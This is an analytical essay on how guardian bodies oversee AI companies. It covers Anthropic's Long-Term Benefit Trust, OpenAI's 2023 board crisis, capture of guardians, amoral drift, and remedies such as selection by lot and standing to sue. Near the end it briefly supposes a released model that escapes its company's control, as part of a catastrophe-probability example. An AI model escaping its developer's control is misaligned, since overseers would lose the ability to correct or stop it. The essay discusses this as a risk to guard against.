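If the reading is correct, Anthropic's founders and employees could together remove the body that had elected the directors they opposed. OpenAI's employees had no legal power over their board in 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. Because neither group at Anthropic could act alone, the trust would have some protection if the founders merely found it inconvenient. It would have less protection in a crisis like OpenAI's, when most of the staff supported the chief executive.

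Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust will lose its Class T share. According to KSL, the company wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but Anthropic set up the trust because it thought those rules alone would not be enough.

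It is also unclear whether the trust agreement is now public. The rules were still undisclosed when Bilanz reported on 22 October. Four days later the company filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) focuses on what they show about the company's funding and suppliers. Loops had hoped that the trust agreement and the voting agreement would be published during the share offering. Without them, outsiders cannot say with confidence how secure the trust is.

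### Who can enforce the trust's purpose

The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can any group of stockholders that has held a large enough stake for long enough.

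The critic who quoted the passage worried that it was a loophole that would let investors control the trustees. Someone else explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. That is probably right, but lenient trustees could still go unchallenged. The company and its investors are the parties most likely to complain if the trustees are too strict. They have little reason to sue over leniency, and the people it would harm have no right to sue.

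A weakness of Anthropic's trust is that it has no equivalent of the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, because Anthropic has never been a charity.

The share sale made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and mission, because stockholders of a listed company need only $2 million in shares instead of the usual 2 per cent. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2 per cent was worth $19.3 billion. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A foundation or a group of small investors who care about AI safety could easily hold that many. Winning would still be hard, but the threat of a lawsuit could make directors record their reasons more carefully.

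### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's only publicly known acts are appointing directors and trustees. There is no public record of it delaying a model or changing a particular safety decision. The lack of a record is weak evidence that it has had no influence, because much of the trustees' work would be private advice. The delays that OpenAI's committee requested were also private until a lawsuit revealed them.

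The trust may have some influence through the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. Narasimhan's experience getting medicines approved is relevant because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. But the company has not said how often the committee has disagreed with management, or what happened when it did.

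In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress under five headings, including technical safety, democracy and the sharing of AI's benefits. The company intends to publish such a report every year. The report ends with about two pages of commentary by the trustees. The guardians at Tony's Chocolonely get the same amount of space in that company's annual report, but they can also go to court.

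Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith", but the company chose both the measures and the evidence. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Independent trustees are well placed to correct a flattering self-assessment, but only if they have information that did not come from the managers who wrote it.

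### Independent of investors, less so of founders

Anthropic's trust is better protected against investors than almost any other guardian body at a company that has raised as much money. Investors cannot elect or remove most of the directors. They have also lost the separate board seat they received in 2023, because the trust and the founders can now choose the whole board between them. Large partners such as Google and Amazon mostly hold non-voting shares.

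A takeover of Anthropic would also be difficult, because its directors could weigh the public benefit before agreeing to a sale and its founders could vote against one. By contrast, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer simply because they thought he was the wrong person to run the platform.

The trust also has no financial reason to favour speed, because it would lose nothing if a delay cut the share price. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 1 per cent fall would cost each of them about $200 million on paper, although their pledges to give away 80 per cent reduce what they personally stand to lose.

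Funders and governments can also put pressure on a company without using votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A company that postpones a product may miss such a target, whoever elects its board. Broadcom's $42 billion of chip notes carry 9 per cent interest, or about $3.8 billion a year on the full amount. The share sale should make Anthropic less dependent on any one investor for a while, but the company has large bills to pay from future sales. In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed restrictions on military uses of Claude, and no class of shares could have protected the company from that threat.

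The trust's independence from the founders is much less certain. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who then began choosing their successors. The trustees depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. Even the company seems to value them as much for their advice as for their oversight. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would make Anthropic "better at anticipating and responding" to the effects of AI on workers and economies.

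Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust is supposed to provide independent oversight, but its control of the board has allowed a founder to help oversee the company's governance. The trust still has the final say over the directors it appoints, though Amodei may influence which candidates it hears about.

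Anthropic defends founder control in its prospectus by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have known the company from the beginning, warned publicly about the dangers of AI and promised to give away most of their wealth. On Mansbridge's selection model, representatives who already share the aims of the people they represent need less monitoring. If the main danger is that investors will push Anthropic to take risks, founders with a majority of the votes are useful allies for the trustees.

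*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critique arguing that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The critique also complains that at least one director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust had shown no visible concern with extreme risks from AI. Competition affects founders as well as investors, because a founder who believes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead may want to release a model that a cautious outsider would hold back. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come when public benefit becomes costly.

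In a dispute of that kind, the founders' 50.1 per cent would not give them a majority on the board. If the trust had filled all four of its seats and its directors agreed, those directors could delay the model or replace the chief executive, and the founders could not vote them out. The founders could still resign and take staff with them, or try to have the trust amended. The trustees would need to have found a fourth director beforehand, to understand the safety evidence well enough to defend their directors' decision in public, and to know what the trust agreement allows the founders to do next.

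## How guardian bodies lose their independence, and proposed remedies

A guardian body can stop protecting anyone while it still exists on paper. This can happen through capture, when it comes to serve the people it should oversee, or through erosion, when it loses its powers through amendment, disuse, vacancy or lack of information. Anthropic's trust faces both dangers, since its trustees learn about the company's models mainly from the company, and one of the trust's board seats stood empty for months. Lawyers have proposed many remedies, but most address only one cause.

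### Six routes to capture and erosion

A company can most easily control a guardian by choosing it. At OpenAI, for example, the company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. Such a rule can weaken oversight even if everyone acts in good faith, because directors like colleagues who are easy to work with, and someone who has criticised the company in public may not seem easy to work with. Bankrupt asbestos companies have similar influence when they find and pay the representative whom a judge later appoints.

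Guardians also depend on managers for information, staff or pay. The OpenAI Foundation can borrow staff from the company, but they still have bosses and careers there. An engineer who tells the Foundation that a safety test was inadequate may be criticising the person who decides her next promotion. Anthropic's trustees reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and must win re-election annually. Only their fellow trustees vote, which limits the company's influence, but a trustee who needs the income still has a reason to avoid being difficult.

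*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, cites research on companies owned by foundations. Keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers appears to protect the mission, and these companies also do well when the directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will develop this sense of ownership in one-year terms.

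Disuse is harder to recognise. The trust's failure to fill a seat on Anthropic's board, for example, strengthened the chief executive, who could break ties. But an unused power may still be effective if managers change their plans to avoid triggering its use. Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private for about two decades, so outsiders could not tell whether the board was strong or merely agreeable.

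A company can directly amend the rules that govern a guardian body, as Magnum did when it introduced a term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served. It can also leave a guardian's powers untouched and loosen the standards the guardian relies on. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a new version in October 2024 replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a post on LessWrong, reports that flexible "public goals" replaced hard commitments to pause training.

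Anthropic's valuation rose so quickly that almost any revision would have coincided with a higher valuation, so the timing does not prove that investors' money caused the change. A company may also find that an early threshold measured the wrong thing. Still, after February 2026, a director who wanted a pause could no longer hold the company to its promise to pause.

Staff and business partners can also threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Partners sometimes have several kinds of leverage at once. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares since November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and had another $10 billion of financing available to Anthropic, subject to conditions. Such a company has to consider how its partners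 would react to a delay, even if their shares carry no votes.

Finally, nobody may have both the standing and the will to enforce the mandate. For example, the stockholders who can sue Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to object to what *Amoral Drift* calls "unsafe but profitable strategies". Trustees are therefore more likely to be sued for being strict than for being lenient.

### What directors bargained for when they sold their companies

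The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect other groups beyond the point where it serves shareholders. They and a colleague tested this by studying "constituency statutes", which more than 30 American states have adopted. These laws let directors consider employees, customers, communities and others when deciding whether to sell a company. Supporters had promoted them as protection for these groups against the effects of takeovers.

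*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million. The companies came from 17 states with constituency statutes. Private equity buyers have strong incentives to maximise financial returns and often cut jobs, so directors who cared about employees should have been especially likely to seek protections for them in these deals.

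The directors had the time and leverage to bargain. The median negotiation lasted almost six months, and in 78 per cent of cases the final price was higher than an early offer from the buyer. The researchers read the sale agreements and the documents sent to shareholders to see who benefited.

| Group | What it received |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | An average premium of 30 per cent over the earlier share price |
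| Top executives, as a team | On average $60.6 million for their shares and $24.5 million in other payments |
| Employees | Limits on dismissals in 3 per cent of sales; temporary protection of pay and benefits, usually for about a year, in 68 per cent |
| Customers | One promise, to respect an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8 per cent of sales, and to continue local investment or giving in 4 per cent |
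| The environment | Nothing |

Even these promises were weak. In 94 per cent of the sales, the agreement expressly prevented employees and other outsiders from enforcing them.

Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that incentives were the most plausible explanation. Executives and directors made money from the sale but had no financial stake in what happened to employees afterwards. Bebchuk and colleagues also considered whether directors had been unsure what the statutes allowed, or had feared that shareholders would reject a deal with protections in it.

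The researchers could not observe sales that directors refused for employees' sake. They answer that directors who cared enough to refuse some buyers would have asked others for protections, which is persuasive because the 110 agreements contain so few. They also did not compare these sales with sales in states without such statutes, but this matters little because the statutes cannot have secured protections that were almost entirely absent.

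However, the statutes only gave directors permission. Shareholders still elected them, and many directors owned shares. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are chosen in other ways and do not personally own the shares their institutions hold. The findings are therefore strong evidence against relying on ordinary directors' goodwill, but weaker evidence about a separate guardian body. Gadinis (2026) writes in lecture slides on AI companies that legal form "widens the freedom to choose" without guaranteeing the choice.

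Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that giving leaders more discretion could shield them from shareholders and create "illusory hopes" that reduce the pressure for protective laws. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it regulated less because it believed a trust already provided enough protection.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. The offer is worth an extra $1,000 to a small shareholder, who would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean. But if her decision has only a one in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome, refusing means giving up $1,000 for an expected benefit worth 50 cents to her. Many decent shareholders may therefore sell to a bidder they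 disapprove of. Directors who want to keep control can anticipate this and have the company start polluting before anyone bids.

Founders can resist investor pressure with high-vote shares or a board that investors cannot replace. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this and still remained exposed, because the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a large financial stake in the company and provide something it cannot do without.

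Young AI companies create superstakeholders by giving shares to employees and suppliers, because they cannot afford to pay everyone in cash. Employees on ordinary salaries and suppliers waiting for payment have reason to want a stable company that avoids gambles, but shares give them a reason to favour risk. The effect on Anthropic's suppliers is uncertain, since Broadcom would gain as a shareholder if a risky product succeeded but could lose as a lender if it ruined the company.

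The chapter's account of OpenAI is openly speculative, and money was not the employees' only reason to support Altman. But the argument about leverage does not depend on why they threatened to leave, since a guardian protected from shareholders may still be unable to run the company without its engineers.

To bring employees' interests closer to the mission, the chapter suggests giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would have to measure safety, and managers have a strong interest in easy targets. The chapter cites research finding that executives nearly always meet comparable social and environmental goals. Harm may also appear long after employees have received their shares, and few people would accept a job that withheld much of their pay for decades.

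Another proposal is for a company to borrow on terms that make abandoning its mission expensive. Lenders could forgo repayment if the company met its social goals, or accept low interest on debt that turned into shares if the founders gave up the mission. The existing owners would then lose part of their stake. The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough lenders would accept such terms. The penalty also has to grow with the company, because a $1 billion loss would hardly deter owners who expected to gain $10 billion from a release.

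Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in a 2023 Harvard Business Review article. He doubted that even inventive corporate structures could "tame the profit motive" in companies that need so much money. He thought that good governance could help for a while, but that catastrophic risks called for extraordinary legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

He returned to the subject in November 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and security. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees, its share classes and what could make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. Tallarita's study of company sales suggests why disinterested trustees might help, since the directors who sold those companies stood to profit personally. But having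 no financial stake does not give trustees a reason to work hard at resisting pressure.

### The case for mission-locked governance

Defenders of guardian bodies can point to the limits of regulation. Hart and Zingales argue that the government cannot make companies bear the cost of every harm they do, and that preventing damage is often cheaper than repairing it, as when leaving coal unburned costs less than removing its pollution from the air. The management scholar Colin Mayer goes further, proposing that directors act as trustees for everyone the company affects, partly in place of outside regulation. The practical part of this argument is stronger for AI, because developers usually learn what a new model can do before any regulator does.

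Lawyers who worked on Anthropic's trust made a more cautious case through the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They called the trust a "modest experiment", which fits their decision to let investors override it more easily at first than later. This is a sensible way to introduce an untested institution, but it leaves the trust easiest to override in its early years, when the company is establishing its practices.

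OpenAI's case also contradicts the strongest form of the incentive argument. Its independent directors dismissed a successful chief executive even though they had no financial reason to do so. Because people sometimes act on a duty that nobody pays them to perform, defenders of guardian bodies can reasonably conclude that it is worth choosing such people and giving them real powers, even if some will disappoint.

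### Guardians who answer to nobody

Most critics expect guardians to do too little. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission well. Such guardians can be "worse than useless" if they harm investors and set back their own cause.

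Fried and Reiter think this has already happened twice. When Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop selling ice cream in the occupied West Bank, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned, and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start potential competitors. Both companies had what they call "fully insulated" guardians, whom investors had no legal power to remove.

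The warning is useful, but two cases cannot show how often guardians backfire. Ben & Jerry's ice cream had been on sale for decades before the board acted, so the main change was that the directors lost control over whether sales continued. OpenAI's researchers may do more good elsewhere, so their departure does not clearly harm the mission. Fried and Reiter also leave out companies such as Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose foundation has interests close to those of investors. This is reasonable for a study of severe conflict, but it leaves only three companies to learn from.

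To protect investors, they prefer a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians, though they acknowledge that it also makes guardians less able to protect the public. Making guardians harder to remove guards against capture but also protects reckless ones, so it helps only if the guardians have good judgement. A company could reduce this conflict by giving guardians narrow powers, such as delaying a dangerous model for a fixed period, and making those powers very hard to take away. A mistaken delay would cost investors money, but it would be temporary.

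### Choosing guardians by court or by lot

A court or public body, rather than managers, could appoint guardians. As the asbestos cases show, this works only if the appointing body finds its own candidates. The guardians would also need protection from dismissal by the company.

A government that appoints guardians could choose people who share its political aims. It may, for example, want an AI company to take more risks, as when the American defence secretary pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on military uses of Claude. Judges are less exposed to such pressure but know little about testing AI models. Splitting the appointments between a court, a scientific academy and the existing guardians would make the body harder for anyone to control, but it would also slow decisions and lead to more disagreement.

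Selection by lot would prevent anyone from choosing a particular guardian. Suppose a company needs to pick five guardians from 20 qualified candidates, five of whom would firmly oppose management over a dangerous product. If management chooses, it can avoid all five opponents. A random draw has about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but only about a 7 per cent chance of giving them a majority.

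A lottery therefore works well for getting an awkward question asked but poorly for securing a veto. Managers would turn their attention to who draws up the list of candidates, which a lottery does not address. A lottery also prevents a company from selecting people for their commitment. In the Kochi experiment, about three in ten of the representatives chosen by lot ended up on the other side. A company might reasonably fill one or two seats by lot and choose the others more deliberately.

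### Paying for independent advice

A separate budget and staff would help guardians who depend on managers for information. Meta's Oversight Board has its own money but depends on Meta to renew it. An endowment would avoid the need for renewal. Employing 20 technical specialists at $1 million each would cost a guardian body $20 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4 per cent annually would need $500 million to cover this, or roughly 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

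Giving a guardian body independent staff would probably create bigger problems than the expense. The staff would need access to unreleased models and security plans, and each would add to the risk of a leak. They would also come from the small group of people who could otherwise work on safety inside a company. Some might hope to return to the industry and hesitate to offend a future employer. Even a good budget is of little use without a right to inspect, because specialists who can see only what managers send them will mostly check the managers' calculations.

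### Publishing the rules and explaining decisions

The easiest remedy is to publish the documents that create a guardian body. Without access to Anthropic's trust agreement, loops could only presume that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. Publication would let outsiders see who can amend the rules and notice attempts to do so. It would also show opponents how many votes they need, though large investors and founders probably know that already.

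Publicity alone does not stop amendments. Anthropic changed its safety policy openly, SaferAI published lower scores, and the company's valuation kept rising. In a February 2026 headline, CNN accused it of ditching its core safety promise. Customers and investors may have disagreed with that description or not cared enough to act.

A duty to explain decisions is better suited to powers that guardians neglect. Faith In Nature's board must record its reasons when it goes against the guardian's advice. A guardian body could likewise have to publish a yearly list of the important decisions it reviewed, the evidence it requested and any plans that changed as a result. Outsiders could then see if it had been inactive, and a body that had worked quietly would get credit for its work.

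Written explanations also create legal risk, because people who sue the company can use them as evidence. Directors who know this will ask lawyers to write something bland, or will raise their real doubts by telephone. Independent audits could check the facts behind the explanations. Project Syndicate's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025) proposes that experts in AI, ethics and other fields audit companies' public-benefit data and governance. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays is also open to capture.

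### Committees required by law

A company that adopted these measures voluntarily could later drop them. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. The requirement would apply even to companies whose founders never wanted a guardian, and managers could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient.

A committee drawn from the board is only as independent as the board. If founders or investors elect the directors, they indirectly choose the committee too. In the United States, each state writes its own corporate law, so a company could move its legal home from a strict state to a lenient one unless Congress acted or enough states acted together. Small startups would have to find directors with rare expertise, and many might appoint respectable people who met twice a year and approved what they were given. To prevent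 that, the law would have to specify the committee's powers and access to information, in addition to requiring that the committee exist.

### Letting outsiders go to court

Giving outsiders standing to sue is the only one of these remedies that helps when the guardians have given up. A law or trust agreement could let an independent charity, a group of employees or a public official sue if the guardians neglected their duties. It should probably limit most claims to facts that a judge can check, such as an unfilled seat, a missing report or a failure to consult.

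Wider standing would attract people with other motives, such as competitors and insurers. A court could require claimants to get permission first, which would filter out weak cases but add delay. That delay matters because a company can release a model long before a judge decides whether its directors should have waited.

### When a pause costs billions

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who "actually gets to say no" when safety and commercial interests conflict. Suppose a guardian wants to delay a model's release for three months, losing $3 billion in sales. Managers believe the model is safe enough, several large customers are waiting for it, and a rival plans to release something similar within weeks.

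| Remedy | What it could do during the pause | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Court or public appointment | Keep managers from replacing the guardian | A government that also wants the release |
| Selection by lot | Put a dissenter in the room | The other members' votes |
| Own budget and staff | Produce a separate judgement of the danger | Refusal of access to the model |
| Published trust documents | Expose an attempt to change the rules | An amendment that the rules allow |
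| Mandatory safety committee | Stop the company abolishing the body | Members who share management's view |
| Duty to explain | Make a decision to go ahead easier to challenge | A carefully written justification |
| Standing for outsiders | Challenge a breach of procedure | A release before the court rules |

The most useful protections are those that guardians have in place before the dispute: secure seats, a veto over the release, and specialists who already understand the model. A guardian with all three could probably survive an argument with managers or ordinary investors. The $3 billion would not by itself ruin a company that had just raised $118 billion, as Anthropic did, although Anthropic has committed much of its money to suppliers. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to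 burn billions in its first years as a public company while asking investors for patience. A pause would make those investors less patient.

None of the seven remedies stops employees from leaving. A guardian can at most persuade some of them to stay, and independent evidence of danger would help. OpenAI's staff had seen no such evidence in 2023. The threat to leave is also weaker when employees have no offer like Microsoft's that year, which would have let OpenAI's staff continue the same work there.

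Competition is a further difficulty, even if everyone stays. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little for society, because "unguarded" companies will take the opportunities that the guarded ones give up. How far this is true depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five companies each plan a release with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because the model escapes the company's control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If one company cancels its release and the others change nothing, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, a substantial benefit from one guardian's decision.

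A pause by one company does much less good if the danger comes from the technology being available at all. A terrorist who wants help making a weapon needs only one company to release a suitable model, so four releases may be nearly as dangerous as five. A pause could even do harm if it moved customers and researchers to a more careless rival. Guardians therefore have a stronger case for acting alone when their own company's testing or security is at fault than when every leading developer is about to offer the same dangerous ability.

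For that second kind of danger, requiring companies by law to have safety committees would not be enough, because each committee could decide differently. A law would have to restrict the release itself or let a regulator do so. Such a law would also weaken the threat to leave, since rivals in the same country would face the same restriction, though companies abroad might not. *Amoral Drift* concludes that people who take the risks of AI seriously should not leave them to private arrangements, and Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the "enduring importance" of external regulation. Guardians inside companies could still give regulators early warning that they would otherwise lack, and guardians with the authority to stop work could do so until the regulator can respond.
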